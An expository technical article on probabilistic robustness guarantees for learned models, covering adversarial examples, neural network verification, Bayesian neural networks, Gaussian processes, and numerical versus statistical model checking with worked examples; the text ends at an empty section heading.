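# Probabilistic robustness guarantees for learned models: Bayesian neural networks, Gaussian processes and statistical model checking

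## What does a guarantee about one trained network leave out?

A robustness guarantee for a machine-learning model is a statement, backed by a proof or by statistics, about how much the model's output can change when its input changes slightly. The model is usually a neural network, a function made of layers of simple units whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples. The best-known guarantees concern whether a single trained network gives the same answer everywhere near a certain input, which is a yes-or-no question.

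Probabilistic guarantees give a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. Some treat the input as random, while others treat the weights as uncertain because a finite training set leaves many settings of the weights plausible. Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes represent that uncertainty directly. The methods for finding the probabilities come partly from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that checks whether a random system satisfies a formal property with at least, or at most, a stated probability.

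### Adversarial examples and proofs against them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to an image could make a classifier err. They found such changes by searching for the small alteration that most increased the network's prediction error. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model that classified the original correctly now errs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most networks of this type, which is widely used on images, still have this weakness.

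*Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Kwiatkowska, 2019) reproduces dashboard-camera pictures in which changing one pixel made a neural network classify a red traffic light as green with 90% confidence, and a green light as red with 56% confidence. Kwiatkowska called the illustration somewhat artificial because a real controller would also have other sensors.

Searching for adversarial examples and finding none proves little. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a small network that classifies handwritten digits, using 200 search steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the attack's worst distortion of an "eight" correctly, but an exhaustive search found a distortion of the same size that it classified as a "two".

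What one would like to prove is local robustness: the model's answer stays the same, or within a set limit, at every point of a region T around an input. For an image x with correct label y, T is usually the set of images in which no pixel differs from x by more than a radius ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the requirement as

arg max_i f_i(x′) = y for every x′ in T,

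where f_i(x′) is the network's score for class i. A deterministic verifier is an algorithm that proves or refutes local robustness for one network with fixed weights. It is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and its negative verdicts are right as well.

Many verifiers use bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through a network layer by layer to enclose all its possible outputs. Interval bound propagation is the simplest kind. Suppose a unit computes relu(x1 − x2), where relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, with x1 in [0.9, 1.1] and x2 in [0.4, 0.6]. The difference is smallest when x1 is lowest and x2 is highest, at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and largest in the opposite case, at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Because relu never decreases, applying it to both ends gives the range of the output, [0.3, 0.7].

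For a whole layer with weight matrix W and offsets b, Gowal and colleagues describe a box by its centre μ and its half-widths r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centre (1.0, 0.5) and half-widths (0.1, 0.1) give a new centre of 0.5 and a new half-width of 0.2, so the interval is [0.3, 0.7] again. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

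The bounds can be loose, though. The unit above belongs to a small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use as a running example. The same layer contains a unit relu(x1 + x2), which has the range [1.3, 1.7] on this box. A unit in the next layer computes relu(x1 + x2) + 3 relu(x1 − x2), and interval arithmetic gives this sum the range [2.2, 3.8]. But both terms are positive on the whole box, so the sum equals 4x1 − 2x2, which has the range [2.4, 3.6]. To reach 2.2, x2 would have to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. In a deep network these overestimates accumulate, and the final box may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network is robust.

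Tighter methods propagate linear functions of the input through the layers instead of plain intervals. If the result is still inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, such as a certain relu unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. Deciding local robustness exactly is NP-complete, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, so no known method is always fast. Faster verifiers compute only a lower bound on the margin between the right class and the others, which proves robustness if it is positive but is inconclusive if it is negative.

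Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors. Running time remains a problem. The winning tool attempted 60,000 proofs on six image classifiers trained to be certifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per proof. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14.33% of those on one network.

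The same experiment indicates how much these proofs cover on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255 (two of a pixel's 255 brightness steps), the network with the highest certified accuracy classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, and the verifier proved it both correct and locally robust on 66.04%. With ε = 8/255, the highest certified accuracy was 35.49%, from a network with 57.19% ordinary accuracy. Gowal and colleagues had reached 32.04% at that radius in 2018, so progress there has been slow for networks of this type.

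The proofs from many verification algorithms also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to the border between two classes can be classified differently depending on the details of the software. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen competing tools gave answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, from one such answer for the winner to 955 for an early prototype. They name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

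### Other weights from the same training

Even if the verifier finishes and its arithmetic is correct, the result applies to one set of weights. Kwiatkowska made this point in 2019 at the end of a survey of verification by constraint solving, search and optimisation, writing that all these methods "assume a trained network with fixed weights".

The proof does not carry over to other weights that training could easily have produced. Training usually starts from random initial values and goes through the examples in random order, and the examples are themselves a sample. The weights would have been different if the people who assembled the data had photographed other streets, or if the same program had run with another seed (the number that starts the random-number generator).

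Accuracy is a poor guide to how much trained models differ, because two models with nearly the same error rate can give different answers to the same input. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) studies a Rashomon set, the models whose test error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) mentions retraining on a resampled data set and changing the seed as two easy ways to produce such models.

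Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how the training seed affects local robustness. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each network when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. Then they ran the leading verifier on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved local robustness for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across the ten networks. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation in proved robustness reached 11.8 points.

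The study's design partly explains the size of these figures. Le and Cao picked radii at which average robustness falls from high to low, where differences between networks show most, and they counted a timeout as a failure to certify. They also used ordinary training, and networks trained for robustness may vary less from seed to seed. Their comparison with eleven published methods for improving certified robustness is therefore only suggestive. The largest gain among those methods was 9.85 points, and no paper gave a confidence interval. The basic finding, that ten networks with similar accuracy differed widely in certified robustness, does not depend on that comparison.

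Training ten networks from different seeds and keeping the best is a doubtful remedy for variation between seeds, even though the user arguably needs a proof only about the one network that goes into the product. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed after seeing the test results. They split their 100 images into halves and compared each network's scores on the two. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that scored well on one half also scored well on the other. For the Mars pictures it fell as low as 0.311. The Mars figure is rough, since it comes from ten networks and fifty images in each half, but it is low enough to cast doubt on whether the best seed on one set of images would be the best on another.

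The reply also leaves out that a locally robust answer can be wrong. Local robustness at a new, unlabelled input means only that the answer is constant nearby. Far from the training data, one network might output "speed limit" throughout T and another, trained equally well, "warning sign" throughout T. A deterministic verifier would certify both as robust. Their disagreement is the only sign that the data do not determine the correct label, and nobody can see it by examining only one network.

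Retrained networks share some faults. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data. The failures of several networks are therefore not independent, and averaging the networks may not remove them. Computing how far the failures overlap requires a description of which other weights were plausible, and how plausible. Kwiatkowska's paper ends by asking for "probabilistic guarantees which properly take account of the learning process".

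### A distribution over weights

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Its designer begins with a prior distribution p(w) over the weights w, chosen before looking at the data. The training set D enters through the likelihood p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in D. For separate examples this is the product of the probabilities p(y_i | x_i, w) of the individual labels. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood:

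p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | v) p(v) dv.

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, both equally likely beforehand, and the observed labels have probability 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second. The posterior is then 2/3 for the first setting and 1/3 for the second. Choosing only the best-fitting setting would discard the second, even though it has a posterior probability of 1/3.

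To classify an input x, a BNN averages over the posterior. Write σ_c(f_w(x)) for the probability that the network with weights w gives to class c. The usual decision is the class whose average is highest,

ŷ(x) = arg max_c E[σ_c(f_w(x))], with w drawn from p(w | D).

When the output is a number and the penalty is squared error, the decision is the average output.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a real network, because the network is a nonlinear function of a very large number of weights. Practitioners therefore use an approximate posterior. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) compares the three usual kinds of approximation.

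Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a long chain of weight vectors, each generated from the one before. It treats the weights as the position of a moving particle and simulates the motion using the equations of mechanics, which lets the chain cover the region of plausible weights faster than small random steps would. It requires no assumption about the shape of the posterior, and the distribution of its samples converges to the true posterior as the chain grows. In practice the chain has to stop, so the result is a finite list of networks.

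Variational inference starts from a simple family of distributions, commonly normal distributions in which every weight varies independently. An optimiser adjusts the means and variances to minimise some measure of divergence from the posterior. Drawing networks from the fitted distribution then takes little computation. If the family cannot match the shape of the true posterior, more computation does not remove the resulting error.

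Monte Carlo dropout is a variational method that multiplies the weights by random zeros and ones, so each draw switches off a random part of the network. Sampling takes almost no compute because it only requires tossing a set of biased coins, but the family of distributions is narrow.

A guarantee computed with any of the three applies to the approximate posterior. If that approximation is far from the true posterior, the guarantee can be misleading even when it is calculated correctly.

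A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions rather than weights, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The modeller specifies a mean for each input and a covariance for each pair of inputs, typically larger the closer together the two inputs are. Learning means conditioning a normal distribution on the observed values. Suppose the values at two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation 0.8. After a noise-free observation of 1 at the first input, the value at the second has mean 0.8 and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With normally distributed noise, the matrix form of the same formulas gives the exact posterior for any number of observations, so GP regression avoids the approximations that a BNN needs. A fully connected BNN approaches a GP as its layers become infinitely wide, but Cardelli and colleagues warn that results carried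 over from GPs to a BNN of finite width are only approximate, with an error that nobody can compute.

### Where the probability comes in

"Robust with probability 0.95" can mean several unrelated things, depending on what is random.

| What is random | What stays fixed | Meaning of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, under a posterior | The training data and the region T | Share of the posterior that belongs to networks with the desired property |
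| The input, under a stated distribution | One network | How often that network answers correctly |
| The training data or the training run | The training procedure | How often training yields a model with the desired property |
| The samples that the checker draws | The model and the property | How often the check goes wrong |

Randomness in the weights is different from randomness in the training run. Le and Cao's ten seeds show how the output of one training procedure varies between runs. A posterior describes how plausible each set of weights is given a single data set and a prior, and training from random seeds need not produce weights in those proportions.

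The checker's sampling can add a layer to any of the other three. A statistical guarantee is an estimate that lies within h of the true value except with probability α. A certain bound is a proved upper or lower limit on a probability, with no sampling error. Suppose a checker draws networks from a posterior and estimates that 95% of them have the desired property, with h = 0.02 and α = 0.01. The 95% describes the model to within h, and the 1% is the probability that the estimate is off by more than h. Drawing more samples reduces h and α but doesn't change the model. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) criticizes layered guarantees for becoming statements about the probability of a probability, and calls for a cleaner definition of robustness. Such statements are hard to read, but the layers measure different things, and merging them into one figure would hide which one is weak.

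### Three definitions of robustness

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give formal definitions of two properties of a BNN. Let S be the set of acceptable outputs. For a classifier, these are the outputs in which the correct class has the highest score. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is locally robust on all of T:

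P_safe(T, S) = Prob[f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T], with w drawn from p(w | D).

P_safe is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior gives an acceptable output at every point of T, so one adversarial example anywhere in T disqualifies a network. It is therefore the share of the posterior that a perfect deterministic verifier would approve. Cardelli and colleagues had earlier estimated the probability of the complementary event, that some point of T moves the output too far, by running a deterministic verifier on sampled networks.

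Decision robustness is local robustness of the single decision that a BNN makes after averaging over its posterior:

ŷ(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T.

This is a yes-or-no property, even though the decision comes from a probability distribution.

Random-input robustness belongs to a fixed network f. It is the probability that the network answers correctly when the input is drawn from a stated distribution μ:

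R(f, μ) = Prob[f(x′) = y], with x′ drawn from μ.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, gives essentially this definition, with μ confined to a small ball around an input x and the network's own answer at x in place of the correct label y. Zhao and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) both call this quantity "probabilistic robustness", the name that the BNN literature uses for P_safe. The two quantities can differ greatly. If adversarial examples fill one millionth of T, a fixed network has a random-input robustness of 0.999999 under uniform sampling but is not locally robust. Zhao considers the high random-input robustness the relevant fact for large models in benign surroundings, where keeping the risk below a threshold is enough. Cardelli and colleagues consider the lack of local robustness decisive in safety-critical uses, since adversarial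 examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space. Which view is right in a given case depends on whether anything is searching for adversarial examples.

P_safe and decision robustness can also disagree, in both directions.

The combined decision of several networks can be robust on a region T even if none of the networks is. Suppose a posterior consists of three equally likely networks, A, B and C, and that within T, A is wrong only at a point a, B only at a different point b, and C only at a third point c. None of the three is locally robust, so P_safe is 0. But at least two of them are right at every point of T, so a majority vote is always right there. Averaging their predicted probabilities gives the same result if the networks are about equally confident. For example, if there are two classes and every network gives 0.9 to the class it predicts, the true class has an average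 probability of (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.63 at a, b and c, and 0.9 elsewhere in T.

The opposite case can arise with ten equally likely networks and two classes. Six of the networks are right on all of T and the other four are not, so P_safe is 0.6. At some point of T, the six each give the true class a probability of 0.51 and the four each give it 0.01. The average is (6 × 0.51 + 4 × 0.01)/10 = 0.31. The wrong class therefore gets 0.69, and decision robustness fails even though most of the posterior is locally robust. A majority vote would have been right, six to four, but averaging takes confidence into account, and the four mistaken networks were far more confident than the other six.

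A high P_safe therefore protects the averaged decision only when the robust networks are also confident. With two classes, let q be the lowest probability that any locally robust network in the posterior gives to the true class anywhere in T. The average probability of the true class is then at least P_safe × q, so the decision is right if that product exceeds one half. At P_safe = 0.6, q must be above 0.83 to meet this condition. At P_safe = 1, the condition is unnecessary for any number of classes, because if every network gives the true class the highest probability, so does their average.

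## How do numerical and statistical model checking find a probability?

Probabilistic model checking offers two main ways to find a probability such as P_safe. Researchers developed both for systems that behave randomly, such as queues, computer networks and machines that break down and get repaired. Numerical model checking computes the probability from the system's states and transition rates. Statistical model checking uses randomly simulated runs to estimate the probability or test whether it meets a threshold. *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) explains both and applies them to the same problems.

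### Markov chains and timed properties

One of their examples is a tandem queue, which is two queues in a row. Messages arrive at the first queue at random times, move on to the second, and then leave the system. Each queue can hold n messages. Both queues start empty, and the question is whether the probability that both fill up within t time units is below 0.5.

The model is a continuous-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a rate R(s, s′) for each pair of states, and labels that record which basic facts, such as "full", are true in each state. The rates out of a state s add up to its exit rate E(s). The probability that the chain leaves s within t time units is 1 − e^(−E(s)t). When it leaves, it goes to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/E(s). The chain's future depends only on its current state.

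PRISM, a model-checking program, comes with a version of the tandem queue in which messages arrive at rate 4n and leave the second queue at rate 4. Suppose n = 2, the first queue is empty and the second holds one message. The next event is either an arrival, at rate 8, or a departure, at rate 4. The exit rate is their sum, 12, so the chain stays in this state for 1/12 of a time unit on average, and the next event is an arrival with probability 2/3.

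Model checkers state properties of such chains in Continuous Stochastic Logic (CSL). Its time-bounded "until" property, written Φ U≤t Ψ, is true of a run if Ψ becomes true within t time units and Φ is true at every moment before that. The formula Pr≥θ(Φ U≤t Ψ) is true in a state s if runs that start in s have this property with probability at least θ. The question about the queues becomes

Pr<0.5(true U≤t full),

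where "true" on the left means that no condition applies while the queues are filling. Parker (2011), in *Continuous-time Markov chains*, gives an example in which the left side matters: after a shutdown, the probability that the system recovers between 1 and 2.5 hours later, without another failure before then, must exceed 0.75.

### Computing the probability

The numerical method first modifies the chain by deleting all transitions out of states where Ψ is true or Φ is false, because once a run reaches such a state, whether it satisfies Φ U≤t Ψ is already decided. These states become absorbing, meaning that a run that enters one stays there. The probability of Φ U≤t Ψ in the original chain equals the probability that the modified chain is in a Ψ state at time t.

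A two-state chain from Parker's lecture shows why the change is necessary. The chain moves from s0 to s1 at rate 3 and back at rate 2. If it starts in s0, the probability that it is in s1 at time 1 is 0.596. But the probability that it has visited s1 by time 1 is 1 − e^(−3) = 0.950, because many runs reach s1 and then return to s0. The "until" property depends on whether the chain has visited s1. Making s1 absorbing stops runs from leaving it, so the probability of being in s1 at time 1 becomes the probability of having visited it.

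The next step, uniformisation, handles the different rates at which the chain leaves its states. Jensen proposed it in 1953. It uses a single clock that ticks at random moments, at a rate q at least as high as the highest exit rate. At each tick, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability R(s, s′)/q and otherwise stays in s. The chain stays for more ticks in a state with a low exit rate, which reproduces its longer stays exactly. In Parker's two-state chain, q can be 3. The chain then moves at every tick from s0, but from s1 it moves with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays.

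The result is a chain that moves in discrete steps, described by a matrix P of step probabilities. The number of ticks in t time units has a Poisson distribution with mean qt, so the probability of exactly k ticks is γ(k) = e^(−qt)(qt)^k/k!. Let v be a column of numbers with 1 for each Ψ state and 0 for every other state. The entries of P^k v are the probabilities of being in a Ψ state after k ticks, one for each starting state. Weighting them by the probability of k ticks gives the answer:

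probability of Φ U≤t Ψ = γ(0)v + γ(1)Pv + γ(2)P²v + …

The same sum gives the probability of being in any chosen state at time t. In Parker's original two-state chain, with t = 1, the mean number of ticks is 3. If the chain starts in s0, the probabilities that it is in s0 after 0, 1, 2 and 3 ticks are 1, 0, 2/3 and 2/9, and the corresponding Poisson weights are 0.050, 0.149, 0.224 and 0.224. These four terms sum to 0.249, and the later terms bring the total to 0.404, which is the probability that the chain is in s0 at t = 1.

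A computer has to stop the sum somewhere. Stopping after k = 12 in this example leaves out terms whose Poisson weights total 0.000016. Each weight multiplies a probability, which is at most 1, so the error is at most 0.000016. In general, the user chooses a tolerance η, and a method by Fox and Glynn finds where to start and stop the sum so that the computed value p̂ satisfies p̂ ≤ p ≤ p̂ + η, where p is the true probability. If p̂ is at least θ, then p is too, and if p̂ + η is below θ, so is p. The result is undecided only if θ lies between p̂ and p̂ + η. Parker, Norman and colleagues, in slides also titled *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, report that η = 10^(−10) is possible without a noticeable loss of speed.

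The checker multiplies v by P, multiplies the result by P again, and so on. This avoids computing the powers of P themselves, which would fill a sparse matrix with non-zero entries. Each multiplication of a vector by P takes time proportional to M, the number of non-zero entries in the rate matrix, and for large qt the number of multiplications is roughly qt. The total time therefore grows at most in proportion to q·t·M, written O(q·t·M).

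This product grows quickly in PRISM's figures for the tandem queue. With a capacity of 31 per queue, the chain has 2,016 states and 6,819 non-zero entries. For t = 2, qt is 260, and the computation took 437 multiplications by the matrix, or about 3 million multiplications of single numbers. With a capacity of 4,095, the chain has 33.6 million states and 117 million non-zero entries. For the same t, qt is 32,772, and the computation took 34,980 multiplications by the matrix, or about 4 trillion multiplications of single numbers. The checker also has to store at least one number for every state. The number of states grows even faster in some other systems, such as a polling system, where one server visits n stations in turn. It has on the order of n·2^n states, so each additional station roughly doubles the number.

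Two shortcuts can reduce the number of multiplications. The first, steady-state detection, applies if the vector P^k v stops changing after enough ticks. The checker can then give all the remaining Poisson weight to the current vector, which saves the most multiplications when t is large. Malhotra and colleagues proposed treating the vector as settled once it was within η/4 of its limit. Younes and colleagues found that this made the range of possible error twice as wide as intended, because the substitution can err in either direction, while truncating the sum only makes the result too low. They use η/8 instead. The limit isn't known in advance, so the checker compares each vector with the one before it. A chain that converges very slowly could pass this test while still far from its limit, so the error bound is less secure than for truncation alone.

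The other shortcut is to stop as soon as the comparison with θ is settled. The terms of the sum are never negative, so once the running total reaches θ, the probability is at least θ. If the running total plus an upper bound on the remaining Poisson weight is below θ, the probability is below θ. Stopping early usually saves few multiplications, because almost all the Poisson weight lies within a few multiples of √(qt) of the mean, and the checker must do most of the multiplications before it reaches that range. In larger versions of the polling system, Younes and colleagues saved around 10% of the multiplications.

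### Testing the probability on simulated runs

Statistical model checking began with Younes and Simmons's *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002). They combined simulation, already an old technique for studying random systems, with acceptance sampling, a statistical test that decides between two hypotheses from a series of successes and failures. Their method requires only a way to generate runs of the system, so it also works for systems that are not Markov chains, including some for which no practical numerical method existed.

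The checker simulates a run by repeatedly drawing a random waiting time and a random next state until the outcome is clear. The slides by Parker and colleagues include such a run for queues of capacity 2 and a time limit of 5 seconds. One message arrives at 1.2 seconds and another at 3.7. At 3.9 seconds one of them moves to the second queue, and at 5.5 it leaves. The queues are never both full in the first 5 seconds, so the run counts as a failure of "true U≤5 full". A run that filled both queues at 2 seconds would count as a success, and the checker would stop simulating it there. The time limit ensures that every run counts as either a success or a failure.

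Each run succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, like a toss of a biased coin. The checker has to decide whether p ≥ θ. The procedure does not depend on what produces the successes and failures, so later researchers could replace the simulated run with a neural network drawn from a posterior.

Because the checker bases its decision on random runs, it may answer "no" when p ≥ θ or "yes" when p < θ. The user sets a limit α on the probability of the first error and a limit β on the probability of the second.

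These limits apply before the test, for a given value of p. They do not give the probability that a particular answer is wrong, although Younes and Simmons at one point write the guarantee as if they did. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 designs with β = α = 0.01, and only ten of them meet the requirement. If errors occur as often as the limits allow, the checker approves on average 9.9 of the ten good designs and 9.9 of the 990 bad ones. Half of these approvals are wrong, even though the test stays within both limits.

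No test can meet both limits for every value of p. With α = β = 0.01, the checker would have to return "yes" with probability at least 0.99 when p equals θ, and with probability at most 0.01 when p is even slightly lower. But the probability of a "yes" changes continuously with p, so it cannot drop from 0.99 to 0.01 at a single point. For example, coins that come up heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4999999 produce nearly identical series of tosses.

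The solution is an indifference region, a range around θ in which the user accepts either answer. If δ is its half-width, the checker decides between

H0: p ≥ p0, where p0 = θ + δ, and

H1: p ≤ p1, where p1 = θ − δ.

The limits α and β apply when one of these hypotheses is true. If p lies in the indifference region between p1 and p0, neither is true, and the probability of a wrong answer about θ has no useful limit. Narrowing this region requires more runs. The numerical method also has a gap, of width η, but narrowing it takes almost no extra work.

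### Wald's sequential test

Younes and Simmons used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each run, the checker calculates whether it has enough evidence to stop, so the number of runs is not fixed in advance.

Suppose that d of the first m runs were successes. The checker computes how probable this series of results would be if p were p1, and divides by how probable it would be if p were p0:

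ratio = [p1^d (1 − p1)^(m−d)] / [p0^d (1 − p0)^(m−d)].

A small ratio favours H0 and a large one favours H1, so the checker accepts H0 if the ratio is at most β/(1 − α), accepts H1 if it is at least (1 − β)/α, and otherwise simulates another run. These two stopping conditions are swapped in the 2002 paper and correct in the 2006 paper.

The limits are approximate because values that give exactly the required error probabilities are hard to find. Wald proved that the actual probability of a wrong "no" is at most α/(1 − β) and the actual probability of a wrong "yes" is at most β/(1 − α). With α = β = 0.01, both bounds are about 0.0101. Wald also proved that the two probabilities add up to at most α + β, so at most one can exceed its target.

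With θ = 0.5, δ = 0.005 and α = β = 0.01, the test can be done by counting. The two probabilities are p0 = 0.505 and p1 = 0.495, and the stopping limits are 1/99 and 99. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98, and each failure multiplies it by the inverse, about 1.02. The ratio reaches the lower limit when successes outnumber failures by 230, and the upper limit when failures outnumber successes by 230, so the checker only needs to track the difference between the two counts.

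We can also use this count to estimate how many runs the test will need. If every run succeeds, the lead grows by one each time and the test ends after 230 runs. If p = 0.6, the lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per run on average, so reaching 230 takes about 1,150 runs. At p = 0.505, the average growth is only 0.01 per run. At p = 0.5, the average growth is zero, and the lead reaches a limit only through random fluctuations.

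Wald's general approximation for the expected number of runs has the same structure. It divides the expected logarithm of the ratio at the end of the test by the expected change in that logarithm per run:

N ≈ [L·B + (1 − L)·A] / [p·S + (1 − p)·F].

Here L is the probability that the checker accepts H0, and A and B are the logarithms of the upper and lower stopping limits, 4.595 and −4.595 in this example. Each success adds S = log(p1/p0) = −0.02 to the logarithm of the ratio, and each failure adds F = 0.02. When p = p0, L is about 1 − α = 0.99, so the numerator is −0.98 × 4.595 = −4.503, the denominator is −0.0002, and N is about 22,500. When p = 0.5, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so Younes and colleagues give a separate formula, which reduces here to (4.595/0.02)², or about 52,800.

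| True probability p | Expected number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 230 |
| 0.6 | 1,150 |
| 0.505 | 22,500 |
| 0.5 | 52,800 |

Lowering the error limits requires relatively few extra runs. Changing α and β from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the required lead from 230 to about 460. The expected number of runs roughly doubles if p is outside the indifference region and quadruples if p equals θ. Narrowing the region requires many more runs. If δ is 100 times smaller, the test takes about 100 times as many runs when p is well away from θ, and about 10,000 times as many when p is at the edge of the region or at θ.

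The number of runs also depends on θ. For θ = 0.99, with the same δ and error limits, Wald's approximations give 455 runs if p = 1, about 990 if p = 0.995 and about 1,900 in the worst case. Results vary less when nearly all are successes, so detecting a difference of 0.01 takes fewer runs. However, the same δ is coarser relative to the failure rate, since the indifference region now includes failure rates from 0.5% to 1.5%. A user who cares about the difference between those rates needs a smaller δ.

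Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error limits needs fewer runs on average than the sequential test when the true probability is p0 or p1. Other tests can need fewer on average inside the indifference region. The sequential test also has no fixed maximum number of runs, so it can take many more than the average. If that is a problem, Younes and Simmons suggest stopping the test at a preset number of runs. Wald had already described how to choose that number with little effect on the error probabilities.

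A run is expected to take at most about qt steps, so the expected running time of the whole method is O(q·t·N). N, which takes the place of M in the numerical method, depends on p, θ, δ, α and β, but not directly on the number of states. The checker has to store only the current state of the run, and it can simulate from the short description of the model without building the full chain.

If the test needs 22,500 runs on the tandem queue at t = 2, it simulates at most about 6 million steps on average when the queues have capacity 31. The numerical method does 3 million multiplications. At capacity 4,095, the test simulates at most about 740 million steps on average, and the numerical method does 4 trillion multiplications. A simulated step takes longer than a multiplication, so these counts are only a rough guide to the running times that Younes and colleagues measured.

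### Deciding a threshold and estimating a probability

CSL formulas such as Pr≥θ ask only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. Estimating the probability itself can take far more runs. PRISM's *Statistical Model Checking* gives a rule, based on an inequality due to Chernoff and Hoeffding, for getting an estimate within h of p except with probability α:

N = ln(2/α)/(2h²).

For h = 0.005 and α = 0.01, this is about 106,000 runs. That is 460 times as many as the sequential test needs if p = 1, nearly five times as many if p = 0.505, and twice as many if p = 0.5.

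Most of the difference comes from stopping early. The rule for estimation fixes the number of runs in advance and has to allow for the least favourable p, while the sequential test ends quickly if the evidence is one-sided. By the usual normal approximation, a threshold test with a fixed number of runs would need about 54,000 for the same limits and δ, whatever the value of p. This is about half the 106,000 runs needed for estimation, because choosing between p ≥ 0.505 and p ≤ 0.495 requires less information than estimating p to within 0.005 anywhere between 0 and 1. Methods that estimate the variance from the runs can produce an estimate with fewer than 106,000, but the error probabilities of their confidence intervals are generally approximate.

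Younes and colleagues argue that a precise estimate is usually wasted effort if it is far from the threshold. This is true if the threshold is given and a yes-or-no answer is enough. Someone who wants to compare two systems, or who has no threshold in mind, needs the estimate despite the extra work.

### Probabilistic properties inside other properties

A CSL formula can contain one probability requirement inside another. Younes and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a square grid while a janitor wanders around it at random and sometimes blocks the way. The robot must reach the far corner within t time units with probability at least 0.9. Until it gets there, it must always be in a state from which it has a probability of at least 0.5 of contacting its base station within t′ time units:

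Pr≥0.9(Pr≥0.5(true U≤t′ contact) U≤t goal).

Sampling alone handles nested requirements badly. To judge one simulated journey, the checker must determine whether the inner requirement is true in each state along the way, and each state needs a separate test with its own simulated runs. If the outer test takes 1,000 journeys and each inner test takes 1,000 runs, the inner tests take a million runs in total, even with only one per journey.

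The inner tests can also be wrong, so the checker sometimes counts a successful journey as a failure, with probability at most α′, or a failed journey as a success, with probability at most β′. Younes and Simmons showed that the proportion of journeys counted as successes can then be anywhere from p(1 − α′) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − β′). They adapted the sequential test to allow for this whole range, which in effect narrows the indifference region. With an outer threshold of 0.9 and δ = 0.005, the distance between the two hypotheses shrinks from 0.01 to about 0.009 if α′ = β′ = 0.001. If α′ = β′ = 0.01, the ranges for p0 and p1 overlap, and no number of journeys can reliably separate the hypotheses. The inner tests therefore need strict error limits, and a journey through many states needs stricter ones because each state is another opportunity for error.

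The numerical method avoids this difficulty because one computation gives the inner probability for every state. Younes and colleagues therefore proposed a mixed method. The checker first computes the inner probabilities numerically and records whether each state meets the inner requirement. It then simulates journeys to test the outer requirement, looking up the recorded answers as it goes. The mixed method takes O(q·t·N + q·t′·M) time, compared with O(q·t·M + q·t′·M) for a purely numerical solution, so it tends to be faster when N is much smaller than M.

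The mixed method treats the recorded answers as certain, which is reasonable unless the inner probability in some state is so close to 0.5 that an error within the numerical tolerance η could change the answer. Memory is a more serious limitation. The checker has to build the whole chain and store numbers for every state, so the mixed method cannot handle the very large systems for which sampling is most useful.

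## When is sampling better than numerical computation, and can its error bounds be trusted?

The operation counts for the tandem queue suggest that sampling is faster on large systems, but they do not show at what size it becomes faster in practice. Younes and colleagues timed both methods on the tandem queue and the polling system, and compared the mixed method with the numerical one on the robot's grid. They used a 500 MHz processor and allowed each process up to 700 MB of memory. The numerical tolerance η was 10^(−6), and the half-width δ of the indifference region was 0.005. They tried error limits α = β from 10^(−1) down to 10^(−8) and averaged ten runs of each statistical test.

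### Memory, time and accuracy in 2006

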